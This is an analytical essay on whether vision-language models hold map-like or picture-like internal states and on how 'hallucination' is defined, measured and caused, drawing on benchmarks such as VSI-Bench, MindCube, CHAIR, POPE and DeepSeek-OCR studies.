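The structure resembles Greenberg's account of maps, in which a mark's type gives a property and its position picks out a place, but it fits a list equally well. A sum of 64 products, each of which can change while the others stay the same, is very much like 64 sentences of the form "D3 is mine". The visible rows and columns are weaker evidence for a map than they seem. Li and colleagues had found a jumbled version of the grid even in probes of an untrained network, and thought correlations between neighbouring squares might explain the geometry.

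Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani hold that a vehicle's format depends on what the system can do with it. If so, the network's rules are better evidence of format than the geometry is. Singh and colleagues cite a neuron with roughly this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. They found that 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth of the network's eight layers (layer 5, counting from zero) follow similarly compact rules about particular squares. A person would apply a single rule to any line on the board, so needing a separate rule for each line is more like using a long checklist. The state therefore has the content of a map, but much of the processing looks list-like, although more than half the neurons in that layer don't fit such rules.

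### Maps that models write out

Researchers can't yet examine large vision-language models in this much detail, so most who study the models' spatial knowledge ask them to write a map. In *Thinking in Space*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a test with over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor spaces. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model they tested, to place the objects in a video on a 10-by-10 grid. They counted the distance between two objects as correct if it was within one cell of the true distance. For adjacent objects, 64 per cent of distances were correct, but accuracy fell sharply for objects further apart.

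Yang and colleagues infer that the model forms a series of local maps rather than one global map. But a single map drawn to the wrong scale would also be more accurate over short distances than long ones. If the map makes a room 20 per cent too large, a distance of two cells is off by 0.4 cells and counts as correct, while a distance of eight cells is off by 1.6 cells and counts as an error.

Gemini 1.5 Pro used what was on the maps when it answered questions about relative distance. It answered 46 per cent correctly without a map, 56 per cent after drawing its own and 66 per cent with the true one. With a finer grid of 20 by 20 cells, it scored 54 per cent with its own map and 78 per cent with the true one. Its mistakes in drawing the map therefore led to some wrong answers.

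Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, found that a model can write a good map but make little use of it. Their benchmark, MindCube, has 21,154 questions, such as what is behind the viewer, about scenes photographed from a few viewpoints. GPT-5 answered 47.6 per cent correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.1 per cent; guessing would give about 32 per cent. GPT-5 got 93 per cent when the camera had only turned on the spot, but 34 per cent when the photographs were taken around a central object and the model had to combine them.

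For experiments on maps, Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 1,050 of the questions. Before any training, the model answered 37.8 per cent correctly from the photographs. When they replaced the photographs with a correct map, it got 32 per cent, about what guessing would give. It did better, at 41.4 per cent, when it also reasoned in words about the map. When they asked it to draw its own map, only 7 per cent of the maps had every relation between objects right. Then they trained it in several ways, including with the objects on the training maps always listed in the same spatial order:

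| What the model learned to produce | Order of objects in training maps | Maps with every relation right | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | No maps | No maps | 52.7% |
| Map, then answer | Random | 46% | 54.3% |
| Map, then answer | Fixed | 89% | 54.4% |
| Map, reasoning, then answer | Random | 35% | 57.8% |
| Map, reasoning, then answer | Fixed | 74% | 60.8% |

The fixed order nearly doubled the share of correct maps from the model that learned to write a map and then answer, but it gained only one correct answer out of 1,050. Wang and colleagues warn that the fixed order gives the model a pattern it can exploit without understanding the scene. Even so, more of the maps were correct, and a system that relied on them should have answered many more questions correctly. The model that also learned to reason from its map gained only three points from better maps. Further training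 by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised its accuracy to 61.3 per cent with random order and 70.7 per cent with fixed order.

### Drawing a map while exploring

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, put GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in a simulated set of three connected rooms with twelve objects. The models chose where to go and where to look, and at each step they wrote down the coordinates and orientation of everything they had seen. In one version they saw images, and in the other they read descriptions such as "chair is front-left and near". The score for the final map averages its accuracy on the objects' positions, the directions between them and the ways they face. GPT-5.2 scored 80.0 per cent with text and 32.2 per cent with images, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.4 and 52.1 per cent. These are the most recent models in these experiments, and newer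 ones may do better.

Seeing the objects was only part of the difficulty. When an object first came into view, the models placed it fairly accurately relative to themselves, with scores around 70 per cent, but later maps often placed it less accurately. When Zhang and colleagues compared each object's position with the previous step, it was at least as accurate in only 56 per cent of cases for GPT-5.2 and 62 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Objects on a paper map stay where they were drawn, but the models may keep no map between steps and work out a new one from their earlier observations whenever someone asks.

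Unlike the small model, these two can use a good map. When given the true map, they answered about 95 per cent of the questions correctly, but writing out their own map before answering made their answers slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' internal beliefs are richer than the maps they write. Alternatively, the models may have no internal map to copy and may answer each question directly from the images they remember. Models with better maps of a scene also tended to answer more questions about it correctly (the correlations with images were 0.57 and 0.65). This fits either explanation, because scenes that are hard to see would make both the map and the answers worse.

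The experiment also tests whether models update outdated maps. After the models had explored, Zhang and colleagues secretly moved or turned four objects and asked the models to look again. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 68 per cent at identifying the moved objects and Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.5 per cent, but they scored only 14 and 24 per cent on the turned ones. (These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed objects and false alarms.) GPT-5.2's new maps gave a turned object its old orientation in 69 per cent of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so in 51 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call this "belief inertia".

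If that is right, these models have something like the valley map after the loggers had been. But the orientation measure counts any repetition of the earlier answer as inertia. GPT-5.2's original maps had only 20 per cent of orientations right, while guessing among four would give 25. A model that can't tell which way a chair faces and writes "north" both times would score high on inertia without holding on to any belief. The position measure gives more convincing evidence because it depends on whether the remaining error points towards the object's old place. Inertia was lower on that measure, at 35 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 14 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

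### Whether image tokens are iconic

Image tokens look like the best candidates for pictures inside a model, because each one in Gemma 3 comes from its own square of the image. If they were iconic in the sense that interests Burge and Block, each token would also represent what is in its square.

But a token's origin doesn't determine what it represents. Vision encoders usually let each patch's vector draw on all the others, so a token from a bare patch of table may carry information about a cup at the other end. The experiment with two coloured squares suggests that models rely on such information, because some of the information behind the answer was in tokens from blank background. These tokens differ from the parts of a photograph, where a piece of blank background doesn't show which of two squares is on the left.

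Image tokens can also pick up information that isn't in the image. In models where text comes first, as we saw, probes could tell from the image tokens whether an object was the one the user had asked about, which the photograph alone can't show.

These results count against the idea that each token represents only its own part of the image. The tokens still keep the image's layout, since probes could read the order of the squares, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro couldn't place objects as accurately as they do if the layout were gone. Each token starts out representing mostly its own part of the image, but the tokens become more like a set of notes about the scene, with information about any one object scattered among them. They seem to capture orientation poorly. GPT-5.2 scored 72 per cent on the positions of newly seen objects but only 34 per cent on which way they faced.

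### Intermediate images

A model that can draw could also make a picture, such as a view from the other side of the table, and use it to answer a question. To show that the model was using the picture, researchers would have to change the picture and see whether the answer changed to match. Better accuracy wouldn't be enough evidence, since drawing also gives the model extra computation. Nor would a plausible picture, since Wang and colleagues found that even correct maps could have almost no effect on the answers.

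In a related experiment from the same study, they gave the small model one or two extra frames from between the original viewpoints. These accurate frames showed roughly what a person might imagine while walking around the scene. The model answered 37.9 per cent of questions correctly with one extra frame and 37.8 per cent with two, the same as with none. A larger model, or one trained to draw its own intermediate views, might do better. But even good pictures of the missing views did not help this model, so there would be little reason to treat such pictures as part of its reasoning.

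### Which states could be false

The Othello network's board state is the strongest candidate for a state that can be false in its own right. It carries information about the board, and the network uses it to choose moves. When the state is wrong about a disc that matters, the network predicts moves that would be legal on a different board, so the error exists before the network outputs anything. In Chalmers's terms, the state is a belief-like generalised propositional attitude. This network never received an image, so the type of input doesn't determine whether a model's internal states are map-like. We therefore can't assume that models that process text have only sentence-like states, or that models that process images have picture-like ones.

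The written maps can be false, but they are outputs in the form of coordinate lists. A false map may copy a false internal one, or the model may have made the mistake while writing. The errors that point towards an object's old position are some evidence of a lasting internal state, but probes and interventions like those used in the Othello work would be much better evidence.

Taken together, image tokens are mostly material from which the model produces its sentences. They contain far more than the model uses, and it is hard to say what the whole collection would represent as true of the scene. But a particular pattern within them can meet all three conditions. The pattern that encodes which square is on the left carries information, and changing it changes the model's answer. If it occurred when the squares were the other way round, it would be false, and the resulting false sentence would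 repeat an error the model had already made. If the pattern was correct but the model wrote "left" because that word usually follows such a question, only the sentence would be false.

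## What counts as a hallucination about text, images and the world

If a vision-language model writes that a square is on the left when it is on the right, most researchers would call this a hallucination, wherever in the model the mistake began. They judge this sentence by comparing it with the image, but they compare other outputs with a document or with the world. An output can be accurate by one of these three comparisons and inaccurate by another. For example, a model that says *The Mirror*'s doctored front page shows two people facing each other describes the picture accurately but not what happened.

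*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" changed. Machine translation researchers first used the word for translations unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document didn't support, even if it was true. Once language models were answering general questions, often with no document to check against, the word also came to cover fluent statements that are false about the world. Liu and colleagues illustrate the resulting confusion with a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model contradicts the passage by replying, correctly, that he is fictional and has no real address.

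### A definition with a reference world

Their remedy, first proposed in December 2025, is to require anyone who alleges a hallucination to specify the standard, a reference world model *W*. *W* consists of the possible states of some world, the possible histories of interaction with it (such as instructions and earlier dialogue), and rules about which states and histories can go together. A view function, *V*, selects the part of *W* that is relevant to the input *x* and available to the model. A conflict policy, *P*, determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. A truth function, *T*(*x*, *c*), then uses *W* and *P* to label each claim *c* true, false or unknown. An output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one of its claims is labelled false.

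For the photograph of the red cup, let *W* be the scene in the photograph, let *V* give the model the whole photograph, and let the conflict policy *P* rank the photograph above anything the user writes. The scene has no spoon, so "There is a spoon beside the cup" is false, and one false claim is enough to count as a hallucination. *P* matters if the user asks what the spoon is made of. A model that answers "silver" hallucinates, because it has accepted the user's word over the photograph. If the user had asked for a story about the table, *W* would be the world of the story, and mentioning a spoon would not be an error.

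The same sentence can be true, false or unknown depending on *W*. If a jug hides a spoon from the camera, "There is a spoon on the table" is unknown relative to the photograph but true relative to the kitchen. If the owner has laid the table since the photograph was taken, the sentence may be false of the photographed scene but true of the table now. Choosing *W* is therefore much like choosing a target in Greenberg's sense.

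The definition is narrower than some others. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes intrinsic object hallucinations, where a caption mentions something that is incorrect or definitely absent, from extrinsic ones, where nobody can verify the object from the image. Suppose a model writes that a cup contains tea, but the photograph doesn't show the inside of the cup. The survey would classify the tea as an extrinsic hallucination, while Liu and colleagues would treat the claim as merely unknown. The broader usage seems better for captions, because a reader who can't see the photograph would assume it shows tea.

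On either usage, an omission is not a hallucination. A caption that doesn't mention the cup makes no false claim, because nobody applies the absence rule to captions. But a redrawn photograph without the cup falsely shows bare table where the cup should be. The definition also needs some adapting for pictures, because it divides an output into claims, and a picture doesn't come already divided.

### How researchers score captions and answers

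Rohrbach and colleagues introduced a score called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

Suppose a model describes the photograph this way: "A red cup stands on a table. A spoon lies beside it." The caption mentions three objects, one of which is absent, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3. One of the two sentences contains an absent object, so CHAIRₛ is 1/2. To decide which objects are present, Rohrbach and colleagues combined people's labels for parts of each image with captions people had written for it. When they used only one of these sources, they wrongly counted more objects as hallucinated.

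CHAIR depends on the words in a caption more than on what the caption claims. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* that it finds objects by matching strings without regard to context, so it can count "orange" as an object when the word refers to a colour. For the same reason, it would count a hallucinated spoon in the true caption "There is no spoon on the table". It would also give a perfect score to "A blue cup stands on a table" when the picture shows a red cup on a table.

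Yifan Li and colleagues found that CHAIR was sensitive to how they worded the instruction and favoured short captions. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), they replaced captions with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), chooses absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the whole collection, or from objects that often appear with those in the image. For the photograph, these might be a giraffe, a chair and a spoon. The third set, called adversarial, catches models that rely on what usually goes with a cup. If half of the questions are about absent objects, a model that always says yes answers half of the questions correctly, so POPE reports precision (the share of yes answers that are correct) as well as accuracy.

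Neither score separates the reasons for a wrong answer. HallusionBench, a 2024 benchmark, was an attempt to separate them. Liu and colleagues use "language hallucination" for cases where a model's language prior, its expectations from text, overrides the image. For example, a model might report a spoon because cups often come with spoons. They use "visual illusion" for cases where the model misinterprets the image. For example, it might mistake a streak of light on the table for a spoon.

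Researchers still use CHAIR and POPE. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE's three sets of questions, along with 9,000 similar questions about another collection of photographs. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues applied CHAIR to captions that six models wrote for 5,000 images. Judging by their baseline figures, the share of mentioned objects that CHAIR marked as absent ranged from 15 per cent for Gemma 4 E4B to 26 per cent for InstructBLIP.

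Newer benchmarks also cover attributes, relations between objects, and conversation. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (Sanogo and Ardiccioni, 2025) uses both POPE and a newer benchmark, MMHal-Bench, which includes questions about attributes and counting. In one example, a model counted 12 cars in a photograph of a car park, then 21 after re-examining enlarged parts of the image.

### Four kinds of error

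All these scores measure false sentences about images. People also use "hallucination" for at least two other kinds of error, and a fourth kind is closely related.

| What is wrong | Example | What it fails to match |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about an image | "There is a spoon beside the cup" | The photograph |
| A sentence about the world | "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", written about a photograph of the tower | The world |
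| A generated picture | The table redrawn with a spoon | The photograph that the user asked the model to redraw |
| An internal state | A state that stands for a spoon, in a model that answers "There is no spoon" | The photograph |

The second error can occur even when the model has recognised everything in the photograph. Neither CHAIR nor POPE would count it, because the Eiffel Tower is in the picture. Whether the third is an error depends on the request, since the spoon is not a mistake if the user asked for an imaginary breakfast.

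The fourth error is a problem for the unified definition. Liu and colleagues summarise hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that the user can observe, but their formal definition covers only the claims in the output. They accept that inaccurate modelling and false claims can occur separately. A model with an excellent internal picture of a scene can still hallucinate by making confident claims about parts it can't see, and a model with a faulty picture can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. The formal definition is more useful for scoring because people can apply it without looking inside the model. But under that definition the hidden spoon is not a hallucination, even though it might lead the model to say something false in reply to the next question.

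Such states are also hard to identify. Several methods try to detect hallucinated objects from a model's internal activity as it writes a caption. Chen and colleagues compared five of them with a detector that used only each object's position in the caption. Given one hallucinated object and one real one, this detector picked out the hallucinated one about 80 per cent of the time on average, compared with 81 per cent for the best internal method. Models hallucinate more objects towards the end of a caption, and some of the internal methods mostly tracked position. So an internal signal can predict a false word without being a misrepresentation of the image.

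### Whether these errors are pictorial

Mácha's claim that the hallucinations of vision-language models are "primarily pictorial" fits the third error and perhaps the fourth. But a model that outputs only text can't output a false picture. CHAIR and POPE measure false sentences, or cases where the model wrongly answers "yes" to a question that supplies the sentence, and anyone would count these errors as propositional.

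Perhaps Mácha means that the sentence is wrong because it doesn't match a picture. But the standard an output fails to meet doesn't determine what kind of output it is. If a critic writes that the Mona Lisa is wearing a hat, the error is in the critic's sentence, even though we check it against a painting. In practice, even the standard is partly verbal, since CHAIR compares a model's captions with labels and captions that people wrote.

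Mácha's own reasoning about language models supports this conclusion. *Language Without Propositions* argues that these models' hallucinations are propositional because their output is text, and this argument works equally well for a model that captions photographs.

The claim is more plausible as a claim about causes. If a model describes a streak of light as a spoon, the error may start in a picture-like internal state and carry over into the sentence. But image tokens are at best partly picture-like, and "primarily" would require evidence that most errors start there and not in the language model's predictions about likely text. Scores based on outputs can't show where an error started.

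Mácha could also be counting image generators as visual language models, and the claim would be right about them. But this reading fits poorly with the footnote's only example, DeepSeek-OCR, which takes in images and writes text. Mácha also notes there that in Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* propositions are themselves a kind of picture. If so, an error can be both propositional and pictorial, but then the errors of text-only models are pictorial too, and the contrast with visual language models disappears. Mácha's argument doesn't need that contrast, because the footnote's conclusion is that what matters is representing factual content that may or may not be accurate.

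### The word "hallucination"

The word "hallucination" suggests seeing things, which may make "pictorial" sound natural. Scientists who study human hallucinations typically define them as perception-like experiences without a corresponding external stimulus, according to *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* (2025). Mácha objects that the metaphor suggests language models perceive things and have experiences, and that it confuses propositions with percepts. It encourages people to think that the model knows the truth and has merely misperceived it. It also makes a basic flaw sound like a rare malfunction. Mácha mentions "confabulation" and "fabrication" as more suitable terms, but keeps "hallucination" because it is customary.

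Some of these objections are weaker when the model takes in images, because the image acts somewhat like a sensory stimulus and misperceiving it may explain a false caption. Predictive processing theories hold that people hallucinate when the brain gives its expectations too much weight relative to sensory evidence, which is roughly similar to what HallusionBench calls a language hallucination.

But a model looking at a photograph does have a stimulus. If it mistakes a streak of light for a spoon, the error is more like an illusion, in which someone misperceives something real. The boundary is unclear in people too, since patients who sometimes see things that aren't there may at other times misperceive real things. A model's description of an image that nobody supplied would fit the usual definition of hallucination better.

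A more important difference is that people can hallucinate without saying or believing anything false. Many people who hallucinate know that what they are experiencing isn't real, which psychiatrists call insight. Someone with insight who hallucinates a spoon on an empty table can truthfully say that there is no spoon. The closest equivalent in a model is the fourth error, where an internal state misrepresents the image but the answer is correct. Image input therefore makes "hallucination" a somewhat better word for a model's internal states, even if the model experiences nothing. It doesn't make it a better word for false captions. "Confabulation" suits those better, though in people it usually means filling gaps in memory, and a captioning model receives the picture as input.

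### A page of text as an image

DeepSeek-OCR blurs the line between text and image further, because its images are mostly pages of text. (OCR, or optical character recognition, means converting an image of text into text.) Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, wanted to know whether a model could store a long text more cheaply as an image than as words. Their encoder turns a page into 64 image tokens in its smallest mode, and into 100, 256 or 400 in larger ones. A language model then writes out the text. The compression ratio is the number of text tokens on the page divided by the number of image tokens. These are some of the results for 100 pages of English:

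| Text tokens on the page | Number of pages | Ratio with 64 image tokens | Precision | Ratio with 100 image tokens | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 10.5 | 96.5% | 6.7 | 98.5% |
| 800–900 | 28 | 13.2 | 83.8% | 8.5 | 96.8% |
| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 16.5 | 79.3% | 10.6 | 91.5% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 19.7 | 59.1% | 12.6 | 87.1% |

Precision is about 97 per cent or higher at ratios below ten and falls to about 60 per cent near twenty, though that last figure comes from only four pages. Wei and colleagues suggest that precision falls because longer pages have more complex layouts and become blurred at low resolution. They add that true accuracy is somewhat higher because some mismatches are only differences in format.

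Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, argue that the model guesses much of the text. They took pages from the same collection and replaced some words with absurd ones, such as "breadboxed" for "published". With 64 image tokens, precision fell from 88 to 77 per cent, but with 256 it hardly changed. On pages of random letters, precision was 20 per cent with 64 tokens and 62 per cent with 256. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system that keeps visual recognition separate from language, lost only five points on the random letters, scoring 90 per cent.

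Liang and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that most of the model's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination". Knowing English isn't enough to reproduce 88 per cent of a particular page, so the image tokens must rule out most of the possible words, and the model uses its language prior to pick from the rest. The test does establish that 64 image tokens often aren't enough to determine which letters are on the page.

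Two of their other criticisms are less convincing. DeepSeek-OCR correctly answered only about 20 per cent of four-option questions about the pages, no better than guessing, but it scored only 27.7 per cent when they gave it the correct text, so compression can't be the main problem. They also found that the model stopped producing usable text at lengths between about 8,500 and 10,500 tokens. That may have little to do with images, since Wei and colleagues give the model's sequence length as 8,192 tokens.

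*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR-2 on fully legible pages with about 5 per cent of the characters changed. The model transcribed about 6 per cent of the scrambled English words incorrectly, and in 13.5 per cent of those cases it wrote the original word. So it silently corrected fewer than one scrambled word in a hundred. Gemini 3 Flash, a general vision-language model, corrected none, so a model can have a strong language prior and still copy what is on the page.

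### Whether a misread word is a pictorial error

In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "ayreadl" as "already". A transcript implies that its words are on the page, so the error in the output is textual. It is a false statement about an image, like the spoon in the caption. A photocopier that turned an "e" into a "c" would make a pictorial error, because it copies marks without reading them.

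One can also classify errors by their cause. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) count mistaking an "e" for a "c" on a damaged page as an ordinary recognition error, but writing something plausible that the image doesn't support or that contradicts it as a hallucination. They tested 18 set-ups, including DeepSeek-OCR-2, on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Some vision-language models added names to lists of people, or replaced one country with another where the scan was clearly legible. Given a patch with no readable text, different models wrote different words, although those that accept free instructions had been told to mark unreadable text as illegible. These errors look linguistic in origin. They barely affect the usual error rates, which count wrong characters or words, but a historian who relies on the transcription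 may repeat them as facts about the world.

The output alone often doesn't reveal the cause of an error. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), a study of editions of Ancient Greek texts, tests systems with altered words. A system that relies on the page should copy the nonsense as printed, while one that relies on its knowledge of Greek should repair it. But a model might also write a repaired word because it misread the letters.

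Lee and colleagues examined the internal activity of a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, while it read single highlighted words. The model restored the original word in 4.9 per cent of cases when they scrambled the letters, and never when they used random ones. They conclude that the model detects the change but rewrites the word anyway. Their evidence is that its attention to altered words was higher on average, and that nearly all the rewriting occurred when its last-layer state was close to the one for the original word. But the model's answer is computed from its last-layer state, so these states should be similar whenever the answers are the same. This similarity can't show whether the model had read the letters correctly in earlier layers.

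Sometimes it isn't clear whether the output is an error. One of the Uruguayan pages misspells the Spanish word for bees as "avejas", and Qwen 3.6 corrected the spelling. The correction is false if *W* is the marks on the page, but true if *W* is what the typist meant. It would also help someone searching the archive for bees.

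## What causes false statements about an image

When a vision-language model writes that there is a spoon beside the cup and there is none, the error may have begun with the image or with the words. Mácha calls such hallucinations "primarily pictorial", which could still be right about their causes if most of them begin with the image. But every vision-language model contains a language model, and language models make false statements without any image. Whatever causes those may also cause some of the false statements about images.

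### Why text-only models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models start making false statements because of how they first learn to imitate a large body of text, and that they keep making them after further training because the usual tests reward guessing.

The first part compares writing with the seemingly easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Suppose half of a collection consists of valid statements from the training text and half of errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a sorter for this collection. If there are |*E*| possible errors, we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and as rejected otherwise. Let *m* be the share of the collection that the model sorts wrongly, and err the share of its own output that is false. Then

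err ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. In words, a model produces errors at least twice as often as it missorts statements, minus two corrections that are usually small.

A model can missort a statement in two ways. If it accepts an error, it gives that error a substantial probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement too little probability, and most of the remainder goes to errors because there are far more possible errors than valid statements. The factor of two appears because valid statements and errors each make up only half of the collection.

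The calibration term *δ* is the difference between how often training text passes the threshold and how often the model's output does. Ordinary training keeps *δ* small because a model with a large *δ* could improve just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large *δ* and imitates the training text badly.

When the model responds to prompts, the first correction becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of false responses to any prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for the birthday of someone the training text never mentions. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives each less than 1/364, so it rejects every response and missorts half the collection. If *δ* is zero,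 its error rate must be at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 per cent. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

Facts like birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one from another. Kalai and colleagues show that a newly trained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in training. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent wrong.

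The second part of the explanation is scoring. If a right answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only help. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model the confidence *t* it needs before answering, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At 90 per cent, a mistake loses nine points. A model that is 80 per cent sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it does better to say "I don't know".

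### The same inequality with an image in the prompt

The proof does not depend on what a prompt contains, and Kalai and colleagues mention that the training data may include "multimodal inputs". A photograph and a question can therefore count as one prompt, and a false caption as an error relative to that prompt. The inequality formally applies unchanged, but it explains less than it does for text.

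The inequality guarantees nothing for POPE's yes-or-no questions, because each has one right answer and one wrong one. The first correction is therefore 1, which cancels 2*m* completely. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, but with two options it guarantees only that a model errs at least as often as the best sorter of its type. The original inequality is more useful for captions, because a photograph has far more false descriptions than true ones.

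The argument about birthdays doesn't carry over to clear photographs. The rule about facts that appear once assumes that the answers to different prompts are unrelated, but spoons, for example, look much alike from one photograph to the next, so a model can learn to recognise them. Nearly every photograph is unique, so if the rule applied, models would be wrong about nearly all new photographs, but several small models answer 85 to 90 per cent of POPE's questions correctly.

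Errors about clear photographs are more like another kind that Kalai and colleagues discuss, where the prompt contains the answer but the model is poorly equipped to extract it. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, partly because the model receives the word in chunks, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts reliably. An image token likewise represents a whole square of pixels and may not capture a small spoon within it. If a jug hides the spoon completely, the error is more like the one about the unknown birthday, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

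The inequality also gives a weaker guarantee for finished models than for newly trained ones. Reinforcement learning can worsen a model's calibration, as it did for GPT-4, and worse calibration increases *δ*, which lowers the bound.

The argument about scoring applies to some image tests but not others. On POPE, a model that replies "I can't tell" gets no credit, so it should guess. CHAIR, by contrast, penalises false mentions of objects but not omissions. In *CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a method called ClearSight lowered Qwen2-VL's CHAIRₛ from 33.2 to 13.5 per cent, but the share of real objects that the captions mentioned also fell, from 68.1 to 38.2 per cent. Optimising for CHAIR alone would produce a model that says very little, so CHAIR can't be the reason models invent objects.

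### Damaged pages and the vision encoder

An error can begin as soon as the vision encoder turns the image into vectors. *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a model reports information as if it had seen it, although the visual evidence is damaged or absent. Its benchmark, DocHallu, covers three tasks and has 2,671 pairs of images, each an original document and a damaged version. All the models tested hallucinated, more often about numbers than about text.

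The difference between numbers and text fits the argument about birthdays, because surrounding words often reveal a missing word but rarely a missing price. If this is the explanation, the models needn't be worse at seeing digits than letters.

Hwang and colleagues then used activation patching to look for the source of the false statements. They found a strong association with errors that arise in the vision encoder and that the language model can pass on and amplify as it writes. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version of patching in which researchers add noise to all the image tokens until the model does no better than chance, then restore one component at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer.

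This kind of evidence shows where information was lost, but that only partly explains a false statement. If a stain covers a price, the encoder can't supply the price, and restoring the encoder's activity from a clean page would help any model. But the loss doesn't explain why the language model writes a price when it could write "illegible". The amplification that Hwang and colleagues report therefore matters as much as the original loss. They also found that filtering the answers with a language model reduced users' exposure to hallucinations by 36 per cent on average, so part of the problem can be fixed without improving the encoder.

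Sometimes the encoder preserves the information in an image, but the model still fails to use it properly. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) compares how models use a passage given as text with how they use it given as an image of that text. The passages conflict with what the models learned in training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could read the images, scoring above 99.5 out of 100 for overlap with the original when asked to transcribe them. But the form of the passage affected how models used it. The paper attributes this to how models combine images with text, a fault that a text-only model can't have.

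### The pull of the question

A prompt can also mislead a model that has interpreted the image correctly. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each on photographs of countable objects, such as three waterlilies. It kept only the photographs in which a model counted the objects correctly when asked. The model then received an instruction that overstated the number, such as "Describe the four waterlilies".

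When a picture showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but they accepted the false one in roughly 20 to 40 per cent of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. When a picture showed more than four, they accepted the false number in up to 80 or 90 per cent of cases, even when it was far too high, and one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

To find the cause, the study examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the input. It replaced each head's output with that head's average output, which removes anything specific to the prompt, and checked whether the model switched to the true number. It then took the heads whose replacement was most effective and disabled them all at once, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models. As a control, it disabled the same number of random heads from the same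 layers.

| Model | False number accepted, all heads working | With random heads disabled | With the selected heads disabled | True number given, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% |

The paper's "at least 40%" reduction is in percentage points; the relative reduction in error was 84 to 97 per cent. Disabling the same heads also made the models less likely to accept a false colour, such as purple for a banana. The acceptance rate fell from 99 to 5 per cent for LLaVA-OneVision, from 80 to 20 for Qwen2-VL and from 85 to 45 for Janus-Pro.

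This is strong evidence that these errors come from copying the question, because the models could count the objects and their answers improved without any change to the image or the encoder. The location of the heads also suggests that the language model is responsible. Many are in its earliest layers, before it has done much to combine the image with the text. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders but the same language model, Qwen2, and they share five of their ten most influential heads, including the top two. A more direct test would disable those heads in Qwen2 itself, give it a passage about three waterlilies, and ask about four.

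Kalai and colleagues' explanation covers only some of these errors. If the errors came from guessing under uncertainty, the models should have accepted a false number more often when they already assigned it a higher probability. That correlation was 0.46 for Janus-Pro and 0.37 for Qwen2-VL, but only 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision. So a model can assign a fairly high probability to there being three waterlilies and still describe four.

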